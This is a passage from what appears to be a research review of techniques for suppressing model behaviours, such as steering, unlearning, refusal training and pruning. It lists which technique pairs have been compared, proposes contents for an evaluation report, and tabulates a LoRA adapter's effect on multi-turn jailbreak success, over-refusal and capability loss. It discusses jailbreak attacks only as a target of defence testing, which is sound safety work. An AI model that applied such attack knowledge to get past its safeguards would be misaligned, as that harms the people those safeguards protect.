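The five techniques make ten pairs, and the studies discussed so far directly compare seven of them. Turani and colleagues compared steering with output-loss unlearning and with representation engineering. Kasliwal and colleagues compared steering with refusal fine-tuning. *RULE* compared training refusals about a chosen person with NPO and SimNPO, which are output-loss methods. Many studies compare output-loss methods with RMU, and Chen and colleagues compared pruning with both.

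The other three pairs are refusal training and representation engineering, ablation or pruning and steering, and ablation or pruning and refusal training. The circuit-restricted edits of Kasliwal and colleagues come close to covering the last two pairs, but they adjust weights within a circuit without removing anything. Direct comparisons of these pairs may exist elsewhere. None of the studies discussed here tests all five techniques on one target.

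### What a report should contain

A report should show the whole curve, including dominated settings, because results at a single strength can mislead, as in the dispute over persona vectors. It should give strength in units that carry over to other models, such as the size of the added vector relative to the activations. It should also state the loss budget, when the evaluator fixed it, and confidence intervals for both axes, as Raj did.

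Readers also need to know how many settings the evaluator tried for each technique and which abilities nobody tested. The comparison should include a prompting baseline with more than one wording. The report should also include results after attack and the attack budget.

Lowet and Kurzeja published enough to fill in much of such a report. This specimen covers their LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Item | Published | Missing |
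|---|---|---|
| Target | Fewer successful jailbreaks, using a pool of 259 harmful requests | – |
| Curve | Jailbreak defence and over-refusal at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 | Capability tests at any strength except 1 |
| Unit of strength | 1 is the strength used in training | Size of the weight change relative to the weights |
| Loss budget | None, since the adapter runs at 1 by default | A limit fixed in advance and a retest on new data |
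| Target effect at 1 | Success of two multi-turn attacks down by 16 to 34 and 28 to 48 points, depending on the training run | – |
| Capability loss at 1 | 4 points on MMLU, 2 on GSM8K, 21 in coding, 14 in tool use | – |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals and three training runs | Intervals that pair each question's results before and after |
| Tuning effort | 16 trials for the adapter's training settings; 288 candidate vectors and 3 strengths for refusal steering; 20 wordings for each type of prompt | – |
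| Abilities not tested | – | A list, which would include fluency and explicit instructions |
| Prompting baseline | A safety prompt and a summary of the constitution | Results for prompts of graded strength |
| Results after attack | Eight kinds of prompt attack | Attacks on activations or weights |

A developer who can accept a loss of 5 points in coding can rule out the adapter at its standard strength, but can't tell whether the loss would stay within that limit at strength 0.5. Running the same four capability tests at the other three strengths would show whether it does, without any new training.
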